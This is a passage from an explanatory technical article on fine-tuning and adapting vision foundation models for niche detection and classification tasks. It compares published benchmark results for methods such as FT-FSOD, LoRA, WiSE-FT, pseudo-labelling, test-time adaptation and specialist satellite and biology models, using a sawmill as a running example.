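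Industrial images gained the most from ten examples, 31 points, and aerial images the least, 11 points. The industrial datasets started low, so a factory that tried an unadapted model and gave up may still benefit from fine-tuning. Many aerial objects cover only a few pixels, and a handful of examples can't add detail that the image lacks.

On medical images, ten examples raised the score from 2.6 to 25.7. Neither prompts nor LoRA had helped Qwen3-VL 8B much on such images. Medical categories can evidently be learned from very few labels if the starting model is a good detector.

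When fine-tuned on all the labels, SAM 3 and LW-DETR score about the same on medical and industrial images, and SAM 3 leads by about five points on documents and sports. Carion and colleagues give LW-DETR an overall score of 59.8 rather than the original 59.4, which would reduce SAM 3's average lead to 1.8 points. A factory with thousands of labelled defects would therefore gain little accuracy from the larger SAM 3, and will probably want the faster LW-DETR.

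### A better method for ten examples

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues reached 41.9 mAP on the same benchmark with ten training examples per class. Their method, FT-FSOD, starts from MMGDINO-L, an open version of Grounding DINO. MMGDINO-L scores 15.7 without adaptation and 33.6 after ordinary fine-tuning.

The FT-FSOD paper lists SAM 3 at 14.3 without adaptation and 35.7 with ten examples, while Carion and colleagues report 15.2 and 36.5. Its SAM 3 scores on ODinW-13 are also slightly lower than theirs, so its figures may come from another version of the SAM 3 paper. With ten examples, FT-FSOD leads SAM 3 by 6.2 points using the FT-FSOD paper's figures and by 5.4 using those from Carion and colleagues.

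Part of the method is a change to the order in which the detector works. MMGDINO-L normally passes its candidate objects through six layers in sequence, and each layer refines the boxes and labels from the one before. FT-FSOD works as follows:

1. The first layer produces a rough version of every candidate.
2. The other five layers each refine that same rough version separately.
3. The program averages the boxes and class scores from all six layers.

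The method adds no new weights, and the layers' mistakes partly cancel out because their weights differ. The shared first step is essential. Without it, running all six layers in parallel scored 27.4 with one example per class on a different benchmark, CD-FSOD, while running them in the normal sequence scored 33.3.

Yu and colleagues add random variation during training to keep the five layers from becoming too alike. This type of detector is already trained to move slightly shifted true boxes back into place. FT-FSOD replaces half of these shifted inputs with random ones, separately for each layer.

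Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder stays frozen while the rest of the detector trains. When the validation score hasn't improved for three passes through the data, the program halves the learning rate and unfreezes everything. After that, it halves the rate again only after eight passes without improvement. The program used the same settings for all 100 datasets, so a new user wouldn't have to tune them.

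Most of the improvement may come from this careful training rather than the new arrangement of layers. On CD-FSOD, simple image changes such as flips and colour shifts, combined with the automatic learning rate, raised the score from 20.8 with no examples to 47.1 with ten per class. Together, freezing the encoder first and rearranging the layers added only 0.8 points, but they added 4.1 with one example per class. There is no such breakdown for Roboflow100-VL, where the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 8.3 points.

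FT-FSOD also had an advantage over SAM 3 because it used the benchmark's few-shot validation images to adjust the learning rate and choose the final version, while SAM 3's few-shot training did not use them. SAM 3 still scored higher on sports (40.3 to 36.2), and the two scored nearly the same on medical images.

On the benchmark's wood-defect dataset, FT-FSOD scored 32.5, while Qwen3-VL 8B reached at most 12.4 with soft prompts. Medical scores were 56.1 on brain tumours in MRI scans, 20.4 on a dental dataset and 8.8 on one set of X-rays. Because these scores vary so widely, an average across medical datasets is little help in predicting the result of a particular project.

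Training MMGDINO-L this way takes four consumer graphics cards (RTX 3090 or 4090) with about 96 GB of memory in total, or half that with smaller batches.

### What each extra label adds

The CD-FSOD results show how quickly accuracy rises with the first few labels. The table gives mAP for Yu and colleagues' method with a smaller version of MMGDINO.

| Images | No examples | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
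|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects in close-up | 7.3 | 49.1 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Aerial scenes | 5.3 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 41.5 |
| Industrial defects | 1.2 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 |
| Underwater organisms | 20.0 | 22.1 | 27.5 | 32.3 |
| Fish | 42.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| Clip art | 48.8 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |

One labelled example per class raised the insect score by 42 points. A single picture can't teach a model much about what an insect group looks like, so the model probably already had suitable features but lacked a link between them and the names. The score for industrial defects rose more slowly and was still below 30 with ten examples, which suggests that the features themselves had to change.

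More labels usually help, but the gains shrink. On ODinW-13, whose categories are more familiar, SAM 3 scored 61.0 with no examples, 66.1 with one per class, 71.8 with ten and 75.8 with all the labels. Potholes were an exception, as the score rose from 29.3 to 45.4 with ten examples and to 58.6 with all the labels. On a shellfish dataset, the score rose from 63.7 to 66.1 with ten examples, then fell to 58.8 with the full set. Inconsistent labels could cause such a drop, so it makes sense to check them before looking for a problem in the model.

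A detector trained on few examples also tends to be overconfident on images that contain none of its target objects. Yu and colleagues tested this by mixing each dataset's test images with images from four unrelated datasets, where every detection is a false alarm. FT-FSOD's score for industrial defects fell from 28.4 to 15.7 with ten training examples per class, and from 15.5 to 5.3 with one. Its score for aerial scenes barely changed. On average, FT-FSOD lost less accuracy than the simpler versions in the comparison. A mill that trains only on pictures of defects should therefore expect false alarms on clean boards, and adding clean boards to the training and validation images is an easy precaution.

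### Small trained detectors

Used computers are a good test of whether to fine-tune a large general model or a small detector, because most of their parts have ordinary names. For *EoL3D*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) photographed 66 old desktop computers after every step of disassembly and marked 24 classes of part, such as screws, memory modules and latches. They trained detectors on 48 of the computers and tested them on 12 others. The F1 scores count a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

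| Model | mAP | mAP, small parts | mAP, large parts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, untuned | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| SAM 3, fine-tuned | 59.3 | 16.1 | 72.4 | 76.2 |
| RF-DETR | 56.4 | 14.9 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.8 | 13.4 | 63.3 | 76.4 |
| YOLO26m | 45.0 | 14.6 | 53.3 | 76.0 |
| Mask R-CNN on frozen DINOv3 | 42.9 | 12.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

Fine-tuning raised SAM 3 from last place to first, but its lead over RF-DETR is uncertain. The test set has only 12 computers, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (56.8 to 66.2 for SAM 3, 52.1 to 63.7 for RF-DETR). The four fully trained detectors have F1 scores within 1.2 points of each other, so SAM 3's higher mAP probably reflects tighter boxes or better ranking more than an ability to find parts the others miss.

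Every model had difficulty with small parts, so fine-tuning a larger model is unlikely to fix poor results on tiny screws. The version with frozen DINOv3 features did worse than the ordinary Mask R-CNN, whose image encoder was updated during training. The two encoders differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that freezing good general features can reduce accuracy when there are plenty of labels.

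The same study fine-tuned the multimodal language model Qwen3-VL 8B on questions about the computers. Its accuracy at naming the operation just carried out rose from 3.7% to 74.1%. Without tuning, GPT-6 Astra scored 24.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25.9%. Qwen3-VL's score for locating a described part rose from 2.1 to 51.1, close to untuned GPT-6 Astra's 52.1. So a small tuned model can match or beat a much larger untuned one on a narrow task.

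However, some of the improvement has little to do with vision. When asked for a plan to remove a part, the tuned Qwen3-VL scored 98.1 with images and 67.9 without them. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66.0. Fine-tuning teaches a model the expected format and the usual answers as well as the visual categories, and testing the model without images shows how much of the gain comes from the format and usual answers.

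The evidence on apples is harder to interpret. In *Generalization vs. Specialization*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of YOLO11, fine-tuned on 468 orchard photographs with 19,682 marked apples, with untuned SAM 3, prompted with the word "apple". Fine-tuning took 8 to 15 minutes on two data-centre graphics cards. The best YOLO11 model had an F1 of 72.2, compared with 59.8 for SAM 3.

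These scores count an outline as correct even if its overlap with the true one is as low as 0.15, so a square shifted sideways by almost three-quarters of its width still counts. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, the order reverses, with the same YOLO11 model dropping to 26.2 and SAM 3 scoring 59.8. The paper reports SAM 3's score at the 0.15 threshold inconsistently, giving it as 63.8 in another part of the results.

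Sapkota and colleagues conclude that SAM 3 draws more precise outlines than YOLO11 and that the usual 0.5 overlap threshold is too strict for crowded fruit. Their study is weak evidence for either model's accuracy, though, because the YOLO11 scores are hard to reconcile. The largest YOLO11 model had a mask mAP@50 of 87.2 on the validation images during training, but an F1 of 26.3 on the test images at the same threshold, even though the test images were slightly less crowded. An error in calculating the F1, such as outlines shifting slightly when the program resized them, seems a more likely explanation than poor outlines.

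The comparison is better evidence that the small model needs little computing time. On the researchers' equipment, the smallest YOLO11 took 45 milliseconds per image and SAM 3 took 2.5 seconds. Carion and colleagues report 30 milliseconds for SAM 3 on a newer data-centre card, so the size of the gap depends a lot on the hardware and software.

### When fine-tuning barely helps

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at the task it is being trained for. Zhang, Doughty and Snoek (2024), in *Low-Resource Vision Challenges for Foundation Models*, studied subjects with few images even on the internet. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered accuracy at classifying circuit diagrams from 19.3% to 15.5%, but raised the score for finding the matching mechanical drawing from 13.2% to 41.8%.

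Both sets of images are technical line drawings, so style alone doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that matching a drawing to a part depends mostly on shape, which general models already represent well. A circuit's function depends on which components are connected, and circuits with different functions can look nearly identical, so training on few examples may pick up accidental features such as page layout. The two tasks also use different scores, so the comparison shows only the direction of each change.

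These results come from older models, and current ones may do better on circuits. They are still a good reason to include the untuned model in every comparison. If the tuned model scores lower than the untuned one on test images, the project needs more labels, a different starting model or a simpler classifier. Longer training will probably make things worse.

### What the model forgets

A model tuned for one task often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the soft-prompt study described earlier, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, LoRA training on niche detection reduced the model's score on general visual questions by 35–56%. A model that used to answer 80% of such questions correctly would then answer only 35–52% correctly. LoRA trains few weights, but that evidently doesn't guarantee against forgetting, because small corrections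 to many layers can change the output a great deal.

The loss matters less if the correction BA is stored in a separate file, because the program can leave it out for general questions and get the original model back exactly. Removing a soft prompt also restores the original model. After full fine-tuning, the original is available only from a saved copy.

Fine-tuning CLIP for faces also makes it worse at general recognition. *Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2025) tested versions tuned to recognise people or to detect two kinds of fake face image. Tuning for face recognition lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test of everyday categories, from 69.8% to 51.6%. The loss was smaller in the versions tuned to detect fakes, and in larger models.

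Fine-tuning can make a model worse at recognising dogs, which a sawmill can ignore. The more serious problem for the sawmill is that fine-tuning can also make the model less accurate on the sawmill's own boards after a change of lamps.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe across ten datasets. Full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on images similar to the training images, but 7 points less accurate on images from a shifted domain.

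The new final layer starts untrained, so its early errors are large. Full fine-tuning corrects them partly by changing the pre-trained features, but only for the kinds of image in the training set. Other images keep features closer to the old ones, which no longer fit the final layer.

A model with three weights illustrates this. Suppose a dead knot gives the input (1, 0) under the old lamps and (0, 1) under the new ones. Pre-training has produced a single feature, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so z = 1 in both cases. The final layer multiplies z by a weight v, which starts at 0. The correct output for a dead knot is 1, and the mill has labels only for the old lamps.

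A linear probe changes only v, which rises to 1, and the output is correct under both the old and new lamps. Full fine-tuning changes both v and b₁. With small steps and a squared-error loss, it stops at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27, whose product is 1, so the output is correct under the old lamps. But b₂ is still 1, because no training image used it, so the output under the new lamps is 0.79, about a fifth too low.

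The features in this example were already perfect, which favours the probe. When the features lack something the task needs, they have to change, and full fine-tuning can be more accurate than the probe even in a new domain. For example, ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP much more accurate on images from new camera traps.

The amount of distortion also depends on which weights fine-tuning updates. Kazakov and colleagues trained SAM 3 on aerial images of cities and tested it on the countryside. LoRA's score dropped the least from city to countryside, but full fine-tuning still scored highest on the countryside. A small drop is therefore not enough reason to choose a method, because accuracy in the new place matters more in use.

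### Training the classifier first

The simplest remedy is to train the final layer alone before unfreezing the rest. In the example, v reaches 1 while b₁ and b₂ stay fixed. The error is then zero, so unfreezing the features changes nothing and the output stays correct under both lamps. In a real model some error remains, but it is smaller and comes from limits in the features rather than from an untrained final layer.

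Kumar and colleagues found that this two-step method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on images like the fine-tuning data and by 10 points on images that differed from it. It adds almost no training time, because a linear probe is quick to train. FT-FSOD's two stages apply the same idea on a larger scale, since the detector's later layers are trained before the encoder is updated.

### Averaging the old and new weights

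WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), leaves the training as it is and blends the model with its original version afterwards:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

Here θ_old and θ_new stand for all the weights before and after fine-tuning. With α = 0 the result is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the tuned one. If a weight went from 0.30 to 0.50, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.40. The result is a single model of the same size, so it runs no slower.

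Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because the tuned model started from the original and its weights usually haven't changed much. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. For CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues built the original model's final layer from the class names, so both versions had the same classes from the start. On shifted versions of ImageNet, WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods, and it also improved accuracy on ImageNet itself.

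The method is less promising when the original model performs very poorly on the task. SAM 3 scored 2.6 on medical images before tuning, so moving its weights back towards the original could easily lose more than it gains. This is easy to check, since trying another value of α requires another test but no more training.

With LoRA, the average takes an even simpler form:

(1 − α)W + α(W + BA) = W + αBA

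The user only has to multiply the correction by α. A mill could try values such as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a few labelled boards photographed under both the old and new lamps, and keep the value that works best across both.

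## What do unlabelled images or a specialist pre-trained model add?

Unlabelled images usually add a few points of accuracy at most. A specialist model that other people have already trained on the subject can add much more, but some specialist models do worse than general ones. A sawmill that photographs thousands of boards a day but has few labels has good reason to try both. It still needs some labelled boards for testing, because most of these methods can fail without any visible sign.

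There are four main ways to use unlabelled images from the target domain: aligning features, pseudo-labelling, adapting at test time and continuing the pre-training.

### Aligning features between domains

Suppose the mill has labelled boards from its old camera and only unlabelled ones from its new camera. Adversarial training tries to make the two sets indistinguishable to the classifier. A second classifier, the domain classifier, looks at an image's features and guesses which camera took it. The network that produces the features trains to get the labels right and to make that guess fail:

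L = L(labels) − λ · L(domain)

L(labels) is the usual loss on the old, labelled boards. L(domain) is the domain classifier's loss, which that classifier is trained to lower, and λ sets the weight given to alignment. If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the divergence term in the Ben-David bound should be small.

The method assumes that each class is about as common in one domain as in the other. Suppose 10% of the old knots are dead, but the new camera films timber from another forest where 40% are. If the feature distributions of the two sets match exactly, any classifier using those features will label the same share of knots dead in both. A classifier that is perfect on the old boards will label 10% of the new knots dead, so it must be wrong on at least 30% of the new knots. The network can also lower the loss by matching new live knots to old dead ones, because the loss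 compares only the overall distributions.

Adversarial training also needs images from the old domain, which for a general model would be its pre-training images. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that such collections are often too large to be practical. The other three approaches can work without old-domain images.

### Pseudo-labelling

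In pseudo-labelling, a model labels new images itself, and a second model trains on the results. Robicheaux and colleagues tested a version called STAC on all 100 of their datasets:

1. They trained a detector, the teacher, on a random 10% of the training images.
2. The teacher drew boxes on the other 90%, and they kept the boxes above a confidence threshold.
3. They trained a second detector of the same design, the student, on the real and the predicted boxes together, with heavy random changes to the images.

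The student is trained with the ordinary detection loss, using the teacher's boxes in place of the missing labels. This assumes that the teacher's confident predictions are mostly right. Suppose the mill's labels include five unusually dark live knots, and the teacher confidently classifies most such knots as dead. If 150 of these wrong predictions on the unlabelled images pass the threshold, the student trains on 150 wrong examples and five right ones. It will probably make the same mistake with more confidence than the teacher did, and using it as the next teacher would reinforce the error further.

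Raising the confidence threshold removes boxes with low scores, but wrong boxes with high scores remain. It can also remove correct boxes, and the student learns to treat any object without a box as background. If the teacher detects rare defects but always gives them low scores, a high threshold trains the student to ignore them.

The gains on Roboflow100-VL were small. These are the mAP scores for three sizes of YOLOv8, a conventional detector:

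| Detector | 10% of labels | 10% plus pseudo-labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 38.7 | 40.7 | 54.9 |
| Small | 41.3 | 42.5 | 56.2 |
| Medium | 41.7 | 42.9 | 56.4 |

For the nano model, pseudo-labels recovered 2.0 of the 16.2 points lost by using a tenth of the labels. Switching to the small model without pseudo-labels raised the score slightly more, to 41.3.

An earlier draft of the paper reported more favourable results, with pseudo-labelling raising the nano model's score from 40.0 to 43.5, compared with 57.4 for training on all the labels. The revised version switched to the standard scoring package, which explains why the fully trained score fell from 57.4 to 54.9 and probably explains much of the change in the other two scores. Both versions say that pseudo-labelling reaches nearly 80% of the fully trained score with 10% of the labels, but the revised results put it at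 74–76%. The nano model already reaches 70% without pseudo-labels, so most of its performance comes from the real labels.

The nano model gained most from pseudo-labels on sports (3.9 points) and least on flora and fauna (1.2), while the medium model lost 0.6 points on documents. Such differences may be hard to detect in a project with a single dataset. When Robicheaux and colleagues trained the nano model ten times on ten examples per class, its score on a typical dataset had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The average over all 100 datasets varied by only 0.2, so the overall gain is probably real. That gain also relied on some extra labels, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using labelled validation images.

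Pseudo-labels can also fill gaps in images that already have some labels. In a 10-shot set, an image may have boxes for one class and none for the others, which teaches a detector that the unmarked objects are background. BEATON, the winning team in a 2025 competition on 20 of the datasets, used pseudo-labels to fill such gaps. It scored 50.1 mAP, compared with 33.3 for fine-tuned Grounding DINO. The team also used an unpublished detector, better prompts and several kinds of image augmentation, so it is unknown how much the pseudo-labels contributed.

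### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model while it is in use. Most methods try to make its predictions more confident, which they measure by entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A prediction's entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent, an influential early method, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on each batch of new images by adjusting only the scales and shifts in its normalisation layers, which are a small share of its weights.

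Lowering the entropy H can make a model more accurate, as well as more confident, because all the images share the same weights. With two classes, let z be the gap between their scores and p the probability of the first. The derivative of H with respect to z is −z · p(1 − p), so lowering the entropy always pushes z further from zero. For an image on its own, this only makes the existing answer more confident, but weight changes driven by other images can change the answer. If new lamps shift every board's features in a similar way, a correction that suits the many clear cases may also move some doubtful ones to the right side of the decision boundary.

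The method therefore depends on the model being right about most of the new images. If it is wrong about most of them, the correction reinforces its errors. Entropy is also zero when the model confidently gives every image the same label, and long runs on unlabelled images can end in that state.

TPT applies the idea to CLIP, one image at a time. It makes 64 altered versions of the image, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and adjusts a soft prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. This can change the answer even for a single image, because the predictions may differ between versions and the adjustment can favour the most common one.

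*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) retested TPT and 14 other methods under the same conditions. The table gives the accuracy of some of these methods with a small, early CLIP model. EuroSAT consists of satellite images in ten land-cover classes.

| Method | Aircraft | Flowers | EuroSAT | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 15.7% | 61.7% | 23.7% | 55.8% |
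| TPT | 17.2% | 62.1% | 28.4% | 57.8% |
| ZERO | 17.5% | 58.8% | 22.1% | 55.8% |
| DMN, simple version | 16.0% | 64.1% | 37.8% | 58.0% |
| ECALP | 16.9% | 66.2% | 30.2% | 59.4% |

DMN and ECALP did better on average partly because they use earlier test images as well as the current one. DMN's 14-point gain on EuroSAT is the largest in the table, but the model still misclassifies more than 60% of the images. A few other methods lowered accuracy on EuroSAT.

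The gains were even less reliable with better starting models. With SigLIP, only one of seven methods beat the unadapted model's average on the same ten datasets, by 0.2 points, and the worst lost 5 points. With MaPLe, a version of CLIP that already had learned prompts, TPT lowered accuracy on EuroSAT from 50.4% to 48.3%. Test-time adaptation helped much more on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs of familiar objects that standard models misclassify. There, ZERO raised SigLIP's accuracy from 45.1% to 61.8%. This pattern makes sense if test-time adaptation mainly helps a model use what it has already learned, which is little help when the model can't tell the categories apart.

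Sheng and colleagues also found that higher accuracy often came with less trustworthy outputs. Their tests included how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This effect is to be expected from an objective that rewards confidence. A user without labels has no good way to choose the method's settings or to notice that it has made the model worse.

### Continuing the pre-training

The fourth approach continues a general model's original training on images from the target domain. With a DINO model, the mill would run the same self-supervised loss on its unlabelled boards, then train a linear probe on the labelled ones. This relies on the loss making the features more sensitive to the differences the mill needs to detect. DINO's loss may instead make the features less sensitive to small cracks, in which case more training on boards would make the cracks harder to detect.

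RemoteCLIP's developers continued training a CLIP model on satellite and aerial images, although they used captions as well as images. Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, compared RemoteCLIP with the original CLIP model on three datasets that were not part of this extra training. With 10% of each dataset as labelled training images, linear probes were 0.4 to 1.7 points more accurate on RemoteCLIP's features than on the original's.

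The improvement was larger for image retrieval. When Agrawal and colleagues ranked labelled images by similarity to a new one, RemoteCLIP scored 10 to 16 points higher than CLIP. The extra training had evidently moved images of the same class closer together, but a linear probe could already separate most of those classes using CLIP's features.

On EuroSAT, labels helped far more than any of the test-time methods. In the same study, a probe trained on 1,620 labelled images reached 90.9% using features from ResNet-18, a small network pre-trained only on ImageNet.

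### Satellite models that help and satellite models that hurt

Agrawal and colleagues matched five satellite models, including RemoteCLIP, with general models of the same architecture and training objective. They froze all the features and trained linear probes on five datasets of ordinary colour images. The table shows accuracy on one of these datasets, RESISC45 (45 kinds of scene), and the range of differences across all the comparable datasets.

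| Satellite model | General counterpart | RESISC45, satellite | RESISC45, general | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatDINO | DINO | 90.7% | 89.0% | +0.1 to +1.9 |
| RemoteCLIP | CLIP | 93.0% | 91.3% | +0.4 to +1.7 |
| Scale-MAE | MAE | 86.2% | 84.3% | −2.2 to +4.7 |
| SatMAE | MAE | 77.8% | 84.3% | −8.8 to −1.2 |
| DINOv3-SAT | DINOv3 | 79.7% | 92.1% | −22.5 to −1.6 |

Scale-MAE and SatMAE were trained on the same satellite images with the same basic task, reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Scale-MAE usually beat the general model, while SatMAE always lost to it, so the details of training can matter as much as the subject of the images. Scale-MAE's training accounts for how much ground each pixel covers, which may help, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that feature.

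The differences were largest for small man-made objects and when labels were scarce. DINOv3-SAT was 35 points worse than DINOv3 on basketball courts. On the UC Merced dataset, it was 46 points worse overall with one labelled image per class, but only 8 points worse when half the dataset was used for training. Choosing the wrong specialist model therefore does the most harm to projects with few labels, which are also the most likely to want one.

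DINOv3-SAT did poorly partly because of the choice of features. Agrawal and colleagues used the single vector meant to summarise the whole image. When they averaged the patch features instead, DINOv3-SAT's accuracy on UC Merced rose from 72.7% to 84.9%, still well below DINOv3's 95.2%. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) also averaged patch features for most models, and used each dataset's full training labels. They found a gap of only 4 points between the two models on RESISC45, and almost none on average over six datasets.

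Such disagreements are common. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers on satellite models. They found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model, dataset and type of test. The scores agreed closely in most cases, but they differed by at least 5 points in 47 cases and by at least 10 in 18. For example, one paper reported a score of 30.1 for the CROMA model on mapping cashew plantations, and another reported 62.2 on the same task. A specialist model's published lead of 3 points is hard to interpret when scores for the same model can vary this much.

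### When satellite models have an advantage

Lehmann and colleagues reduced this problem by running 100 models through the same software. General and satellite models classified colour images about equally well. DINOv3 averaged 76.8 over six datasets, and DOFA, the best-ranked satellite model, averaged 76.5.

The results changed when the images included infrared and other bands that general models don't normally accept. The table compares DINOv3 with OlmoEarth, a satellite model, after LoRA fine-tuning for segmentation. Scores are the average overlap between predicted and true areas, out of 100. DINOv3 received only the colour bands, while OlmoEarth received every band it supports.

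| Task | Images | DINOv3 | OlmoEarth v1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Satellite, many bands | 76.3 | 88.8 |
| Burn scars | Satellite, many bands | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| Farm fields | Satellite, 10 m per pixel | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Buildings | High-resolution satellite | 88.5 | 86.0 |
| Land cover | Aerial (FLAIR #2) | 56.3 | 45.7 |

Much of the 12.5-point lead on floods probably comes from the extra bands, since water absorbs infrared light strongly and so stands out in them. Several other multispectral satellite models also scored above 84 on floods, while the leading general models scored between 72 and 78. When Lehmann and colleagues adapted the input layers of 53 general models to take the extra bands for classification, 49 became less accurate. A specialist is therefore a sensible first choice for a project that depends on infrared, but DINOv3 is likely to be better for sharp aerial photographs.

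Other rankings are similarly mixed. In *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), ConvNeXt models pre-trained on ImageNet rank near the top on most capabilities, while DINOv3-SAT comes first in two of the nine rankings and eleventh in two others. *Earth AI* (2025) is more favourable to specialists. It reports that, with all weights fine-tuned, Google's satellite model outperformed a model pre-trained on ImageNet by an average of 14.93%. Each model had the same training set-up, but the comparison comes from the satellite model's developers.

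### BioCLIP 2 and species

The case for a specialist model is much stronger for species. The first BioCLIP was CLIP trained further on about 10 million images of living things (*BioCLIP*, 2023). For its successor, Gu, Stevens and colleagues collected 214 million images of 952,257 kinds of organism (*BioCLIP 2*, 2025). About 151 million came from members of the public and 52 million from museum specimens, but only 0.6 million from camera traps.

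Training pairs each image with the organism's common name, scientific name and place in the tree of life, from kingdom down to species. This gives the text encoder the Latin names that ordinary captions seldom contain. These are zero-shot accuracies for BioCLIP 2 and the better of two general models on each test:

| Test | BioCLIP 2 | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 83.8% | 36.9% (SigLIP) |
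| Rare species | 76.8% | 47.6% (SigLIP) |
| Insects | 55.3% | 27.3% (SigLIP) |
| Camera traps | 53.9% | 33.7% (SigLIP) |
| Birds | 74.9% | 66.5% (CLIP) |
| Diseased and healthy leaves (PlantVillage) | 25.1% | 28.5% (SigLIP) |
| Plankton | 3.9% | 2.4% (SigLIP) |

Over all ten tests, BioCLIP 2 averaged 55.6% and SigLIP 39.5%. Gu and colleagues removed copies of the test images from the training set, so memorised photographs are unlikely to explain the lead. But the training data included many of the test species, labelled by name, so, as with SAM 3 and wildlife, the result is weaker evidence of how well the model handles species missing from that data.

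Some of BioCLIP 2's advantage comes from the species names. With one labelled image per species and no names, it identified 48.1% of camera-trap animals and DINOv2 identified 47.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. BioCLIP 2's features were still much better on other subjects. On fungi, it scored 70.3% with one example, compared with 32.8% for DINOv2.

BioCLIP 2 also does well on some tasks its training labels didn't cover, such as recognising an animal's habitat or physical traits. Gu and colleagues report that it beats general models such as SigLIP and DINOv2 on such tasks by an average of 10.9%. They also found that its features keep differences within a species, such as those between young and adult animals, largely separate from differences between species. But these tasks all involve living things, so the results give no reason to expect it to do well on welds or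 timber.

### MedSAM3 and the need for a box

*MedSAM3* fine-tunes SAM 3 on a much narrower range of data, four medical datasets, and tests the resulting specialist model on other images from the same four. The table gives Dice scores out of 100. U-Net is a conventional segmentation network, trained separately on each dataset.

| Images | SAM 3, text only | MedSAM3, text only | SAM 3, text and box | MedSAM3, text and box | U-Net |
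|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 0.0 | 26.7 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| Optic cup in the eye | 0.0 | 8.3 | 83.0 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| Skin lesions | 21.9 | 56.9 | 81.8 | 90.6 | 87.6 |
| Bowel polyps | 0.0 | 14.4 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 82.4 |

When prompted with text alone, MedSAM3 was better than SAM 3 but far worse than U-Net, which needs no prompt. MedSAM3 beat U-Net only when it also received a box drawn from the correct answer, so its high scores measure how well it outlines a target more than how well it finds one. The scores also don't measure how well MedSAM3 would work at a new hospital or on a type of lesion outside its training data.

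Some specialist medical models do have a clear advantage over general ones, as UNI does over DINOv3 on tumour slides. But you can't predict whether a model will have this advantage from the word "medical" in its name.

### Can a well-tuned network do without pre-training?

Specialist pre-trained models may look good partly because their developers compare them with weak alternatives. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested this for satellite images, genomics and forecasting by training networks from scratch on only the labelled data for each task and tuning them carefully.

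For satellite images, Xu and colleagues' automated method, DASHA, starts with a Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional network. It searches for the best filter size in each layer and the best spacing between the pixels that each filter reads. It then tunes the training settings and trains the resulting network. They also fine-tuned and partly tuned the pre-trained models. The table gives some of the average scores over nine classification tasks.

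| Model | Pre-training images | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DOFA-Large | 8 million | 78.80 |
| CROMA-Large | 2 million | 78.03 |
| DASHA | none | 77.85 |
| SatMAE-Large | 0.7 million | 77.75 |
| Clay | 70 million | 77.33 |
| Swin-Base, a general model | 14 million | 76.69 |
| Wide ResNet, standard design | none | 73.97 |

DASHA scored higher than seven of the ten satellite models and came within a point of the best. Its networks were about three to ten times smaller than most of the satellite models. The standard Wide ResNet scored almost 4 points below DASHA, so a specialist that beats an ordinary network trained from scratch with default settings may not beat one that has been tuned.

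The comparison may understate how well the specialist models perform. Xu and colleagues say that their versions of the pre-trained models scored consistently lower on earlier benchmarks than the original papers reported. Also, all nine tasks are classification tasks, and specialist models may be more useful for mapping floods or fields.

Pre-training should help most when labels are scarce, but only one satellite model beat DASHA when Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 20% of each task's training data. However, 20% of the EuroSAT training images that Agrawal and colleagues used would be 3,240 labelled images, far more than many niche projects have. The result is therefore weak evidence about a project with ten examples per class.

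Later work supports parts of the argument but does not repeat the test. Lehmann and colleagues included a baseline that applies random filters to the image and trains only a linear probe on the output. On TreeSatAI, a dataset for identifying trees from aerial images, this baseline scored 64.2 with all the bands, close to the 64.6 of TerraMind, a large satellite model. On four other datasets it averaged 65.5, far below OlmoEarth's 78.4, so pre-training clearly helped there. They did not train a tuned network from scratch, so their results do not show whether newer satellite models such as OlmoEarth would beat DASHA by more than the models of 2024 did.

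## How can one tell in advance whether adaptation is needed?

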